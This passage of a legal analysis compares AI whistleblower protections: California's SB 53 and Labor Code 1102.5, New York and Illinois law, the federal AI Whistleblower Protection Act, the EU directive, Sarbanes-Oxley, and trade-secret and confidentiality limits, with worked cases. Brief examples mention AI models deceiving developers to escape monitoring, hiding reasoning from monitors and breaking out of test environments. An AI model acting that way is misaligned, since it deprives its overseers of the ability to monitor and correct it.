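- A model deceives its developer in order to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

LawAI, a legal research institute, finds it unclear how many employees the law protects. It could cover everyone in information security, because protecting model weights from theft addresses the risk of an incident, or only the members of the safety team who work on catastrophic risks. Before reporting anything, an employee has to guess which reading a court will adopt, and a wrong guess could leave her unprotected.

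Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also objects that employees should be able to raise concerns before they end in such dramatic events. This misreads the list of incidents, which determines whose job qualifies. A covered employee can report a danger before anyone has died. Luskin has a stronger complaint about the people the law leaves out, who include contractors, consultants, external auditors and company staff whose work does not directly address these incidents.

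### What a covered employee may report

A covered employee may report that her company has broken the act, or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. She does not need to show that the company broke any law, which is SB 53's main advance on earlier Californian law. The definition of catastrophic risk then takes back part of what this gives her. The company's development, storage, use or deployment of a model must create a foreseeable and material risk of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

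1. It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
3. It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The act does not count a fall in a company's share value as property damage. It also excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and harm from the federal government's lawful activity. Luskin objects to the exclusion for government activity, citing lawful atomic bomb tests in Nevada that injured people.

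LawAI criticises the numerical thresholds because a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify. It also criticises the single-incident rule because a model might contribute to hundreds of deaths at different times and places without any one event passing the threshold. It reads the definition as excluding a cyberattack that a human directs, whatever its scale. That reading may be too strict. If a user gives one instruction and the model then spends a week breaking into power companies unsupervised, a court could find that nobody exercised meaningful oversight. But an employee would be relying on an argument that no court has yet tested.

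SB 53's main safety duties apply to models above the computing threshold, but its whistleblower chapter refers to foundation models, which are general-purpose models of any size. An employee of a frontier developer is therefore also protected when reporting a catastrophic danger from one of the developer's smaller models.

### Evidence and permitted recipients

SB 53 requires "reasonable cause to believe", a standard that California courts already apply to other whistleblowers. The employee's belief must be reasonable given the facts she had, but it need not turn out to be correct. Luskin suggests that she would have to show that the risk was foreseeable and material, but the statute requires only reasonable cause to believe that it was. Even that can be hard to show with a new technology. An employee may know that a model hid its reasoning from its monitors without being able to say whether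 the likely result is an embarrassing failure or a disaster with more than 50 victims.

The standard for using a large developer's anonymous internal line is lower, requiring only good faith. LawAI points out that an employee with an honest but poorly supported fear may use the line, but has no claim under the act's ban on retaliation if the company identifies and punishes her.

She may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. Luskin finds it unclear whether the act means California's Attorney General or the federal one. It fairly clearly means California's, because from 2027 the Attorney General must send the state legislature a yearly summary of these employee reports, and only California's can have that duty. Luskin also finds it unclear whether a member of Congress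 is a federal authority, and that question remains open.

The act does not list the state's Office of Emergency Services as a recipient for an employee's warning of danger, even though the office receives companies' incident reports and accepts reports from the public. Nor does it list journalists or nonprofits. Inside the company, a compliance officer who has no authority over the employee and no responsibility for safety incidents may not qualify as a recipient either.

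### Proving retaliation and getting a remedy

Employers rarely admit that they dismissed someone for a report, so the rules of proof matter. Under SB 53, the employee must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal, even if it was not the main reason. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. This is a higher standard of proof than the employee has to meet.

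*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The timing would not help her much unless a statute such as SB 53 protected what she had reported. If one did, and she could show that her report played some part in the decision, OpenAI would have to supply strong proof of its own account.

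An employee can also ask for a court order before trial, for example to keep her job while the case continues. The judge must issue appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, and must consider whether refusing would deter other employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. Such an order could help a safety researcher more than damages three years later, because her knowledge of an unreleased model goes out of date quickly.

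SB 53 is vaguer about money. It preserves an employee's remedies under other laws and lets a court award her lawyers' fees if she wins, but it does not mention back pay or damages. Luskin expects employers to litigate over this omission. LawAI points out that a company can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking the act's transparency rules and at most $10,000 under the Labor Code for retaliation, a trivial sum for a large frontier developer. But an employee who also has a claim under California's general whistleblower law can seek damages, which could be large at a company where equity makes up much of the pay.

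### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code covers almost every employer and employee in the state, whatever the employee's job. In the version on FindLaw, it protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are disclosing a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. They may report it to any government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

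The protection covers employees even before they report anything. An employer may not punish an employee because it believes she has disclosed something or might do so, because she refused to take part in a violation, or because a relative made a report. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect employees from punishment for a relative's report, although spouses in the Bay Area often both work in AI.

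Work Lawyers' *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law* explains that an employee who wins a retaliation claim can recover lost pay, damages for emotional distress and, if the employer acted with malice, punitive damages. Since January 2024 the law has presumed retaliation if the employer acts against an employee within 90 days of her report, unless the employer rebuts the presumption. SB 53's chapter contains no similar presumption. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that a disclosure can qualify even if the recipient already knew about the problem. The engineer could therefore be protected even though the manager she told had ordered the team to skip the test.

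Section 1102.5 has two gaps that matter in AI. It protects only reports of legal violations, so it does not cover an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law. It also does not apply when an employer acts against someone for violating the confidentiality of trade secret information, an exception that SB 53's whistleblower section does not contain.

The two laws are more useful together because SB 53 turned several kinds of unsafe conduct into violations that any employee can report under section 1102.5. A large frontier developer must now follow its own published safety framework. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with that framework. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. LawAI considers the ban on false statements especially important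 because, for the first time, the law protects employees who tell the authorities that a company's public safety claims are untrue.

### New York and Illinois

New York already protected reports of danger in every industry. Section 740 of its Labor Law covers current and former employees and many independent contractors who report a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that the protections apply even if the danger threatens only one person. Before going to a public body, an employee must normally make a good-faith effort to notify her employer, with exceptions that include imminent and serious danger.

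The RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025, unlike SB 53, had no chapter on employees. But an employee who reports that a developer has breached the Act's duties is reporting a violation of law, and so can rely on section 740.

Illinois has also adopted a frontier safety law, SB 315. Separately, since January 2025, the state's general Whistleblower Act has protected employees who report conduct by their employer that they believe in good faith poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the conduct is legal. Many OpenAI and Anthropic employees must rely on California's narrower rules, however, because both companies have their headquarters in San Francisco.

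### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced S.1792 in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The text of U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers current and former employees and independent contractors, regardless of what they work on. They could report three things:

- a violation of federal law during the development, deployment or use of AI;
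- a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology.

The bill has neither SB 53's restriction by job nor its threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion. An employee who found that anyone on the office network could copy a leading model's weights would need only a reasonable belief to report it, and would not have to predict what a thief would do with them. She could tell a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, her supervisor or a colleague with power to act, but the bill does not protect disclosures to the press.

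The bill would forbid dismissal, blacklisting and harassment, and would apply even after the job ended, when a former employee may still depend on references. An employee would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If she had no final decision after 180 days, she could take the case to a federal court and have a jury trial. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and damages that include her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration, which Luskin says SB 53 permits.

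Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says the bill gives whistleblowers six years to file a claim. That limit applies only to the later lawsuit, which also has a separate three-year limit that starts when the employee learns the relevant facts. The bill sends the first complaint through an existing procedure for aviation whistleblowers, which normally allows 90 days to file. Unless Congress changes the text, an employee who waits a year to complain could lose her claim.

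In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (July 2026), Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues judged that the bill already met most of the requirements for strong legislation but had gaps. Outside evaluators who test models under contract might have no protection, probably because the bill defines an employer as whoever pays the individual for the work. The testing firm pays the evaluator's salary, so a developer that cancelled the firm's contract might not count as her employer. The bill also leaves out violations of state law, including SB 53, unless the same conduct breaks a federal law or amounts to mishandling a danger.

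In late September 2026, as senators were about to leave Washington to campaign for the midterm elections, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips a recorded vote. Any single senator can block such a request (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*). The attempt failed, and Legal 500 still described the bill as pending on 5 November.

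### Could Congress override the state laws?

Congress might pass a law that weakens state protections before it passes one that replaces them. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that it would require safety frameworks, audits and incident reports from the largest developers, and would block state laws on AI model development for three years. Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into several bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would move to the federal level. Generally applicable state laws, such as those on privacy and civil rights, would survive.

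SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so the effect of pre-emption on employees would depend on how Congress worded the federal law. Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it regulates employment in every industry. But if Congress blocked SB 53's safety duties, employees could no longer report breaches of those duties as violations of state law. New federal duties would restore some protection, since section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal statutes. Protection for reporting dangers that break no law is the most vulnerable to pre-emption, because it exists only in SB 53's own chapter and applies only to frontier developers. A company could argue that the chapter regulates AI development, and an employee could answer that it regulates dismissals. If the company won, federal law would not protect these reports unless S.1792 had passed.

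Senators were negotiating a separate proposal that would create a duty of care for developers and stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reports that the talks had stalled by 29 September. President Trump had already suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI. His December 2025 executive order tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider onerous. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), records objections from both parties, including Florida governor Ron DeSantis's argument that an executive order cannot block the states. SB 53 remains enforceable unless Congress or a court decides otherwise.

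### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU AI Act has extended the Whistleblower Directive to reports that a company has infringed the Act. Before then, an employee could rely on the directive only if the same facts also breached another EU law within its scope, such as the rules on product safety, data protection or network security.

The directive covers more people than any of the American laws in the table. It protects employees, the self-employed, shareholders, managers, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and former staff, as well as people who work for contractors and suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation because of the report. Someone who reported anonymously and met the other conditions is protected if the company later identifies her.

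To be protected, an employee must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when she reported it. She may go to a public authority without first reporting to the company. If she shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted for good reasons.

The directive covers a danger only if it involves a breach of law, which it defines broadly to include conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger will often be a breach. The directive is harder to apply to a model that a company develops but never puts on the European market, because the AI Act largely exempts research and development before a model's release.

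The directive works through the national laws of the member states, so it can help an engineer in Dublin or Paris, but a colleague in San Francisco with a Californian contract could hardly rely on it.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley adds at listed companies

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud or violations of the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules. It already covers employees of Alphabet and Meta, and it covers those of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic once that company registers its shares for trading or has to file regular reports with the Commission.

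The act does not mention AI or physical danger. It protects an employee who reports a safety problem that the company has also hidden from investors. Suppose a listed developer told shareholders that every model had passed a set of safety tests. An employee who knew that a team had skipped the tests could reasonably suspect fraud, provided that investors would have cared. She would have no fraud to report if the company had openly told shareholders that its next model might be dangerous and then trained it.

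The law protects reports to a supervisor. As Luskin notes, the employee could also take her concern to Congress or a federal agency, and her remedies would include reinstatement, back pay with interest and special damages. To seek them, she would have to file a complaint with the Department of Labor within 180 days. In 2024 the US Supreme Court made these cases easier to win by ruling in Murray v. UBS that an employee need not prove that her employer meant to retaliate, only that the report contributed to her dismissal.

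### Three cases

An engineer outside the safety team maintains a large frontier developer's data systems in San Francisco and discovers from a log that the safety team skipped a test. She is probably not a covered employee. If the company's published framework promised that test, however, she has reasonable cause to believe that the company broke SB 53, and section 1102.5 protects her if she tells her manager or a state agency. If the framework left the test to the team's discretion, she can report only a danger, which section 1102.5 does not cover. Her protection therefore depends on how her employer worded the framework. The company can revise it, but has to publish any material change within 30 days and explain why. Before she speaks, she should compare the log with the framework and with anything the company has said publicly about the test.

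**A lawful but dangerous training run.** A safety researcher at the same company believes that its next model will be able to escape human control. The company has followed its framework, told no lies and decided to continue. Section 1102.5 does not protect the researcher. SB 53 covers her job, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes both development and loss of control, so she can report before the model is released. She still needs reasonable cause to believe that an escape could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Records of an earlier model breaking out of a test environment would support her case much better than a general argument about intelligent machines. Under S.1792, she would not have to estimate the number of victims, but she would have to explain why the company's response was inappropriate.

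SB 53 would probably not protect a colleague of hers in data systems who had the same fear about the same run. Luskin argues that employees in that position have another remedy, because California courts let people sue over dismissals that violate public policy. The colleague could argue that SB 53 itself shows a public policy against silencing such warnings. The company could reply that the legislature chose which employees to protect and left her out.

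**A contractor who tests models.** An independent contractor gets an unreleased model to help with a biological weapon during testing. He reports this, and the company ends his contract. He may have better evidence than any employee, but SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect employees, not independent contractors. He could argue that he was really an employee, especially if he worked full time for one company for a long time. If an agency supplied him, section 1102.5 sometimes treats the client company as an employer too, although the definition may leave out many salaried professionals. New York's law might cover him if he worked there, the EU directive would cover him in Europe if he was reporting a breach, and S.1792 would cover him if the developer paid him directly. In California, he would be safest settling his legal status with a lawyer before he reports.

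### How wide should protection be?

Luskin argues that SB 53's qualifications will make litigation long and expensive, and that employers will exploit every phrase. The qualifications may have an effect even before any case reaches court, because an employee who is unsure whether she qualifies for protection may keep quiet. Luskin contrasts SB 53 with the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, whose protection against retaliation does not depend on the amount of money involved.

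There are serious arguments for narrower protection. LawAI accepts that employees responsible for handling safety incidents are usually best placed to judge a risk, so limiting protection to them should produce better-informed reports. Broad protection also makes it harder for employers to dismiss people. Once an employee has made a protected disclosure, the company may need clear and convincing evidence to justify dismissing them for an unrelated reason, and if every vague fear counted, managers would hesitate to remove poor performers. Protecting more people also allows more people to take confidential technical information outside the company, the risk that Bullock and Arnold warned about. The agency receiving the reports may also struggle to handle them. LawAI says that California's Attorney General needs specialised expertise to evaluate these reports and has no clear mandate to act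 where nobody has broken the law.

These arguments are better reasons to limit what people may report than to limit who may report it. The reasonable-cause standard already excludes employees who are guessing, and SB 53's short list of recipients keeps the information away from competitors. A salesperson who has seen the test results has the same evidence as the researcher who produced them, so there seems to be little reason to protect only the researcher from being fired for reporting them.

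A severity threshold is easier to defend because it separates disasters from ordinary disputes about product quality. But New York requires a substantial and specific danger rather than a minimum number of casualties, which an employee would have to forecast. S.1792 uses nearly the same words as New York but applies them to almost any employer that uses AI, from a hospital to a bank, and does not define an appropriate response. Congress could address much of the concern about breadth by limiting the danger provision to companies that develop advanced models, while still protecting everyone who works for them.

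## When a confidentiality agreement gives way to a safety report

A law that stops a company from dismissing an employee over a report may still let the company sue her for revealing its secrets. If the engineer tells a state official about the skipped test, she could keep her job but be sued for breach of contract or for disclosing a trade secret. Her defence depends on which claim the company brings and whom she told.

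### What each duty of secrecy forbids

Confidentiality agreements and non-disparagement clauses bind only the people who sign them. Trade-secret law can also bind an employee who never signed anything, if she knew or should have known that she had to keep the information secret.

| | What it forbids | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Sharing the company's non-public information, whether or not it has commercial value | Dismissal, damages, a court order to stop |
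| Non-disparagement clause | Criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts | Damages, a court order, and any benefit the contract ties to silence, such as vested equity in OpenAI's old exit papers |
| Trade-secret law | Obtaining a trade secret by improper means, or disclosing or using it in breach of a duty of secrecy | Damages, a court order, seizure of copies and, in some cases, prison |

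The U.S. *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* lets a company sue an employee in federal court for its actual loss and any unjust gain, or for a reasonable royalty instead. If the employee acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can add up to twice that amount and make her pay the company's legal fees.

Someone who warns a regulator is very unlikely to go to prison for it. Stealing a trade secret carries up to ten years under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter, but prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. An employee who shows a failed safety test to an official normally doesn't fit that description, unlike one who sells a training method to a competitor.

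### The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act

The same act contains the main American exception, in section 1833(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code. An employee is immune from criminal and civil liability under any federal or state trade-secret law if she discloses a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". She may do so directly or indirectly, so her lawyer can deliver the report, and she does not have to prove the violation she suspects.

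Before 2016, the criminal statute exempted only reports to a government body with legal authority over the violation. An employee who picked the wrong agency could lose the exemption. The statute now exempts reports to any government official, which helps in AI, where it is often unclear which agency is responsible.

The act also lets anyone include a trade secret in a court filing made under seal, which keeps the document from the public. An employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation may give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case, so long as she files it under seal and otherwise reveals it only by court order.

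The immunity applies to trade-secret law and does not mention contracts, so a company could instead sue over the same document for breach of a confidentiality agreement. The engineer could argue that enforcing the agreement would defeat the purpose of the immunity and violate public policy. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against legitimate whistleblowers, but she would not know whether a court would refuse in her case until after she had made her report.

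Employers must mention the immunity, or refer to a policy on reporting suspected violations, in any contract that governs confidential information, including contracts with contractors and consultants. An employer that fails to do this can still sue the person it didn't notify for ordinary damages, but it cannot recover the extra damages or legal fees. This penalty is mild, considering that knowing about the immunity might have persuaded that person to speak up.

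### SEC Rule 21F-17 and the complaint about OpenAI

Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 21F-17, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, provides that "no person may take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with the agency's staff about a possible securities violation. It expressly forbids enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to block such communications. The main exception covers information about the legal representation of a client. Once an employee has contacted the staff, the rule also lets them talk to her without her company's lawyers' consent.

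The SEC (2011) adopted Rule 21F-17 under the Dodd-Frank Act, and it took effect in August of that year. Enforcement began in 2015 and has concentrated on separation agreements and other employment documents, according to *SEC enforcement actions under exchange act rule 21F-17*. The engineering contractor KBR was the first company to pay a penalty. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that represented the whistleblower, puts it at $130,000 in *Rule 21F-17 Violations*, a very small sum for a frontier AI developer.

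In *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?*, the lawyer Keith Paul Bishop calls the rule's wording "outrageously broad" because it covers any action by anyone. Companies have usually settled instead of testing that objection in court. The breadth matters for AI because a rule limited to listed companies would not have applied to OpenAI in 2024.

In July of that year, OpenAI employees complained to the SEC. According to *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson et al., 2025), they alleged that OpenAI had imposed onerous non-disparagement clauses, made staff give up the payments Congress intended for whistleblowers, and required staff to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. The last allegation fits the rule best, because an employee who must ask permission to contact a regulator has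 to reveal herself to her employer, and the employer can refuse.

OpenAI has stated that it does not "prohibit" disclosures to law enforcement agencies. Wilson and colleagues object that this may not be a promise not to punish employees who make them, and that it does not appear to cover disclosures to Congress. The statement also does not answer the allegation that employees needed the company's consent, because a company can require permission for disclosures without prohibiting them. The complaint was still unresolved in June 2025, almost a year after the employees made it.

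Even a complete victory would have done little for the engineer, because Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. If skipping the test misled investors, she can report it to the SEC regardless of her contract, but the rule does not help her if skipping it only endangered the public.

### California's ban on contracts that block reports

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report the act protects. Because the ban covers enforcement, it also applies to confidentiality agreements signed before the act took effect in 2026. Those agreements remain valid for most purposes, but a company may not use them to block a protected report to the Attorney General.

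A second clause forbids developers to enter into contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting law-breaking under section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law. The clause does not mention enforcing existing contracts, so an employee with an older contract would have to rely on section 1102.5 itself or on public policy.

An earlier draft of SB 53 named only rules, regulations and policies. LawAI warned that this would probably not cover an agreement negotiated with one employee that did not reflect a wider company policy. The enacted text names contracts, so it covers such agreements. However, it contains no equivalent of the federal immunity from trade-secret claims.

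### Articles 21 and 24 of the EU directive

Under Article 21 of the European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), a person who properly reports a breach does not violate any restriction on disclosure and incurs no liability "of any kind" for the report. If the company sues her for breach of secrecy, defamation, copyright infringement or disclosure of trade secrets, she can rely on the report to seek dismissal of the case. Under Article 24, no policy, condition of employment or agreement, including an agreement to take disputes to private arbitration, can waive these rights.

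The protection applies only if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the information she disclosed was necessary to reveal the breach. The log showing that the team skipped a test would meet that condition, but the model's weights almost certainly would not. The directive also leaves in force the rules on classified information and lawyers' professional privilege, so it would not protect someone who passed on a state secret or the company's legal advice.

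The EU Whistleblower Directive requires member states to penalise companies that hinder reports or bring vexatious proceedings against reporters. American employees have no equally general defence. Even if a company loses a secrecy case against an American whistleblower, the case may deter her colleagues from reporting.

### Should safety reports to government override these agreements?

LawAI argues that an ideal whistleblower law would let no contract waive its protections. The argument for applying that principle to safety reports has five premises:

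1. Some employees know of serious dangers that the government has no other timely way to discover.
2. Officials who learn of such a danger in time can do something to reduce it.
3. Confidentiality agreements deter employees from telling them.
4. An employee's signature cannot sign away the safety of people who are not parties to the contract.
5. A confidential report to an official does the company little harm compared with the danger it may help to prevent.

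If all five hold, the law should make confidentiality agreements unenforceable against these reports, and should do so before anyone needs to make one.

Large developers must now send California a regular summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and companies could cite this requirement to dispute the first premise. But each company writes its own summary, and if the summary omits the skipped test, an employee may be the only person who can correct it.

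The evidence for the third premise is plausible but thin. Wilson and colleagues quote an anonymous survey in which one AI employee believed that using government channels would have breached the agreements they had signed. One answer does not show how common that belief is. The legal reasoning is stronger. Even an invalid agreement can keep employees quiet, because few people will risk their savings on a judge finding it unenforceable. For the same reason, the rule has to be clear in advance.

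The fourth premise responds to the objection that adults are free to sign away their rights. LawAI answers that very few people seriously consider refusing a job over its confidentiality terms. This is true, but it would be equally true of many contracts that courts readily enforce. The better answer is that the employee is signing away a warning that would have benefited other people, without their consent.

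The second premise is the most doubtful, because an official may lack the expertise to assess the report or the power to act on it. That is a reason to give the official both. It does not strengthen the company's claim to the employee's silence, though it does reduce the benefit to weigh against the harm to the company in the fifth premise.

### The trade-secret objection

Companies object to the fifth premise because safety reports may reveal valuable secrets to outsiders. LawAI, which supports stronger protection, explains that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's weights and algorithms by hiring one of its employees. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research.

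Wilson and colleagues reply that a warning need not contain a trade secret. The method of a safety test might be one, but a finding that the model is dangerous may not be. This argument is stronger for some findings than for others. A report that the team skipped a test reveals nothing that a competitor could use. But a detailed record of what an unreleased model can do might show a rival which line of research is working, and a company could reasonably call it a trade secret.

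Their second reply is that an employee who does need to reveal a secret can give it only to the authorities. An official who receives a training method will not build a competing model with it. This kind of disclosure also has a precedent in American workplace safety. A federal rule on highly hazardous chemicals requires employers to make trade-secret information available to people who investigate incidents and audit compliance, and allows employers to ask those people to sign confidentiality agreements.

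The remaining risk is that the recipient leaks the secret or loses it to hackers. SB 53 partly addresses this by exempting employees' reports from the state's public records law. The Attorney General may share the reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets or security. The law allows only staff with a specific need to know to see the risk summaries that companies send to the Office of Emergency Services. It sets no equivalent limit for employees' reports to the Attorney General, though these could contain equally sensitive material. Extending the limit to them would be an easy way to address the companies' concern about leaks.

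Wilson and colleagues also argue that few whistleblowers are known to have harmed a company by revealing trade secrets. They cite Theranos, the blood-testing company whose technology did not work, as a case in which the supposed secret was itself the wrongdoing. The small number of known cases is weak evidence, since current law deters such disclosures and leaks from confidential reports might never be discovered.

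The objection is strong against a right to publish secrets but much weaker against a right to report them in confidence. A sensible rule, much like the European necessity test, would let the employee give an official whatever is needed to show the danger and protect the rest, which would almost always include the model weights.

### Copying documents as evidence

An official is more likely to act on a test log than on the engineer's memory of one, but copying the log creates a separate legal risk. The federal immunity covers disclosing a secret and does not mention copying it. It expressly does not protect otherwise illegal acts, such as gaining unlawful access to material, so it would not excuse using a colleague's password to open the log. If the engineer opened the log with her own account during her ordinary work and gave a copy to her lawyer, she can argue that the copy was part of the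 protected disclosure.

In extraordinary circumstances, the Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a judge order the seizure of copies before trial and without first hearing from the employee. The company must show, among other things, that it is likely to prove misappropriation by improper means and that the employee would otherwise hide or destroy the material. The court must hold a hearing within seven days unless the employee agrees to a later date. These conditions make seizure unlikely if she has handed one document to her lawyer, but more likely if she has put a whole project folder on a private drive.

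Under the European Union's whistleblower directive, a person who reports is not liable for how she obtained the information unless obtaining it was itself a crime. She would therefore not be liable for copying a file in breach of company policy, but hacking into a server would still fall under national criminal law.

An American employee can reduce the risk by taking nothing and telling the official the log's title, date and location. But the company might delete the log before anyone asks for it. A lawyer can advise her on which risk is greater. She may show the lawyer the secret if her purpose is to report a suspected violation of law.

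### Telling a nonprofit evaluator

If the engineer takes the log to a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, the federal immunity does not cover a disclosure meant only for the nonprofit's staff, because they are neither officials nor her lawyers. SB 53 does not list them as recipients, and Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC. These limits apply even if the staff understand the log better than any official would and are just as discreet.

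She might argue that she was reporting to the government "indirectly", through the nonprofit. The argument is plausible if she gave the nonprofit the log in confidence so that it would pass the log to an agency. It fails if she wanted the nonprofit's opinion before deciding whether to report. If the nonprofit employs lawyers, it could be safer for her to give the log to one who is acting as her attorney.

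The European Union lets a company appoint an outside body to run its reporting channel, and a report made through that channel counts as internal. The engineer could then report to a nonprofit that her employer had appointed, but she could not assume the same protection for one she chose herself. Whichever law applies, she can describe her worry in general terms, using only public information, without breaching a confidentiality agreement.

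### Telling a journalist

None of the American exceptions covers a trade secret given to the press. The federal immunity requires disclosure in confidence to an official or a lawyer, or a filing under seal. An engineer who gave a reporter a trade secret to expose a safety problem would probably not be prosecuted, since she would not be trying to enrich anyone, but the company could sue her for damages and seek an order against further disclosures. Her good intentions would mainly affect whether the court added extra damages for malice.

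An engineer has much more freedom when she gives an opinion. If she tells a reporter that her employer takes too many risks, she doesn't reveal a trade secret. If she relies on public facts, she doesn't break a confidentiality agreement either, and only a non-disparagement clause could stop her.

The directive can protect public disclosures, including those of trade secrets, but only if they meet the conditions in its Article 15. Article 21 then applies to them as fully as it does to confidential reports.

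### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

The hardest case for American law is confidential information about a danger that breaks no law. For example, a safety researcher might find that an unreleased model can help a novice make a biological weapon, even though her company has complied with every rule. California's SB 53 protects her if she is a covered employee and has reasonable cause to believe that the danger meets the act's definition of catastrophic risk. Her company may not use a contract to stop her from reporting the test results to the state's Attorney General, or retaliate against her for doing so.

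The company could still sue under federal or state trade-secret law if the results count as a trade secret. The federal immunity would not protect her, because it requires a suspected violation of law and she suspects none. She could argue that the lawsuit is itself retaliation, which SB 53 forbids. That argument should be strong against a claim under California law, but a court might hold that a state employment statute cannot defeat a federal claim.

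She would be safer if she could honestly identify a possible violation. If the company has told the public that its models cannot help with such weapons, her results suggest that it made a false statement about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 prohibits. The immunity then applies even if the company later proves that it spoke in good faith. Two researchers with the same results could therefore face different risks if only one of their companies had made public claims about safety.

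Wilson and colleagues want Congress to extend the immunity to information that poses a significant risk to public welfare. The change would fit the existing structure because the secret would still go only to an official or a lawyer. If companies worry about their secrets, LawAI suggests that the law could protect reports of danger only when they are made to a designated government office that can handle them securely. Without such a change, the researcher's safest course is to report what the model did in the test and leave out how the company built it.

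## Who outside the company can receive a report

An outside recipient helps the engineer most if it can keep her identity secret, understand her report about the skipped test, and act on it, and if the law still protects her when she reports to it. No recipient meets all four conditions well. The American agencies that can force a developer to act are still hiring people who understand AI, and the nonprofits that already have this expertise lack enforcement powers.

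The table compares the main recipients. The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models.

| | Keeping her identity secret | Understanding the claim | Power to act | Legal protection for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Duty of confidence while the office first reviews a hotline call | Hiring; has sought money for outside experts | Can investigate, sue and seek penalties | SB 53 and section 1102.5, if she qualifies |
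| EU AI Office | Anonymous two-way inbox | Specialist staff | Can demand documents and examine models; the Commission can fine | EU directive, for people it covers |
| SEC | Strict legal limits; anonymous tips through a lawyer | Expert in fraud, not in AI | Can investigate and sue over misled investors | Securities matters only |
| Congress | Depends on the member's office | Varies | Hearings, subpoenas, new laws | Uncertain under SB 53 |
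| Her own lawyer | Professional duty and legal privilege | Usually needs an expert | None, but can deliver the report | Trade-secret immunity, if she suspects a violation of law |
| Nonprofit adviser | A promise, usually without privilege | Some have AI experts | None | Usually none |
| Journalist | A promise, backed by law in some states | Varies | Publicity | Almost none in the United States |

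### State attorneys general

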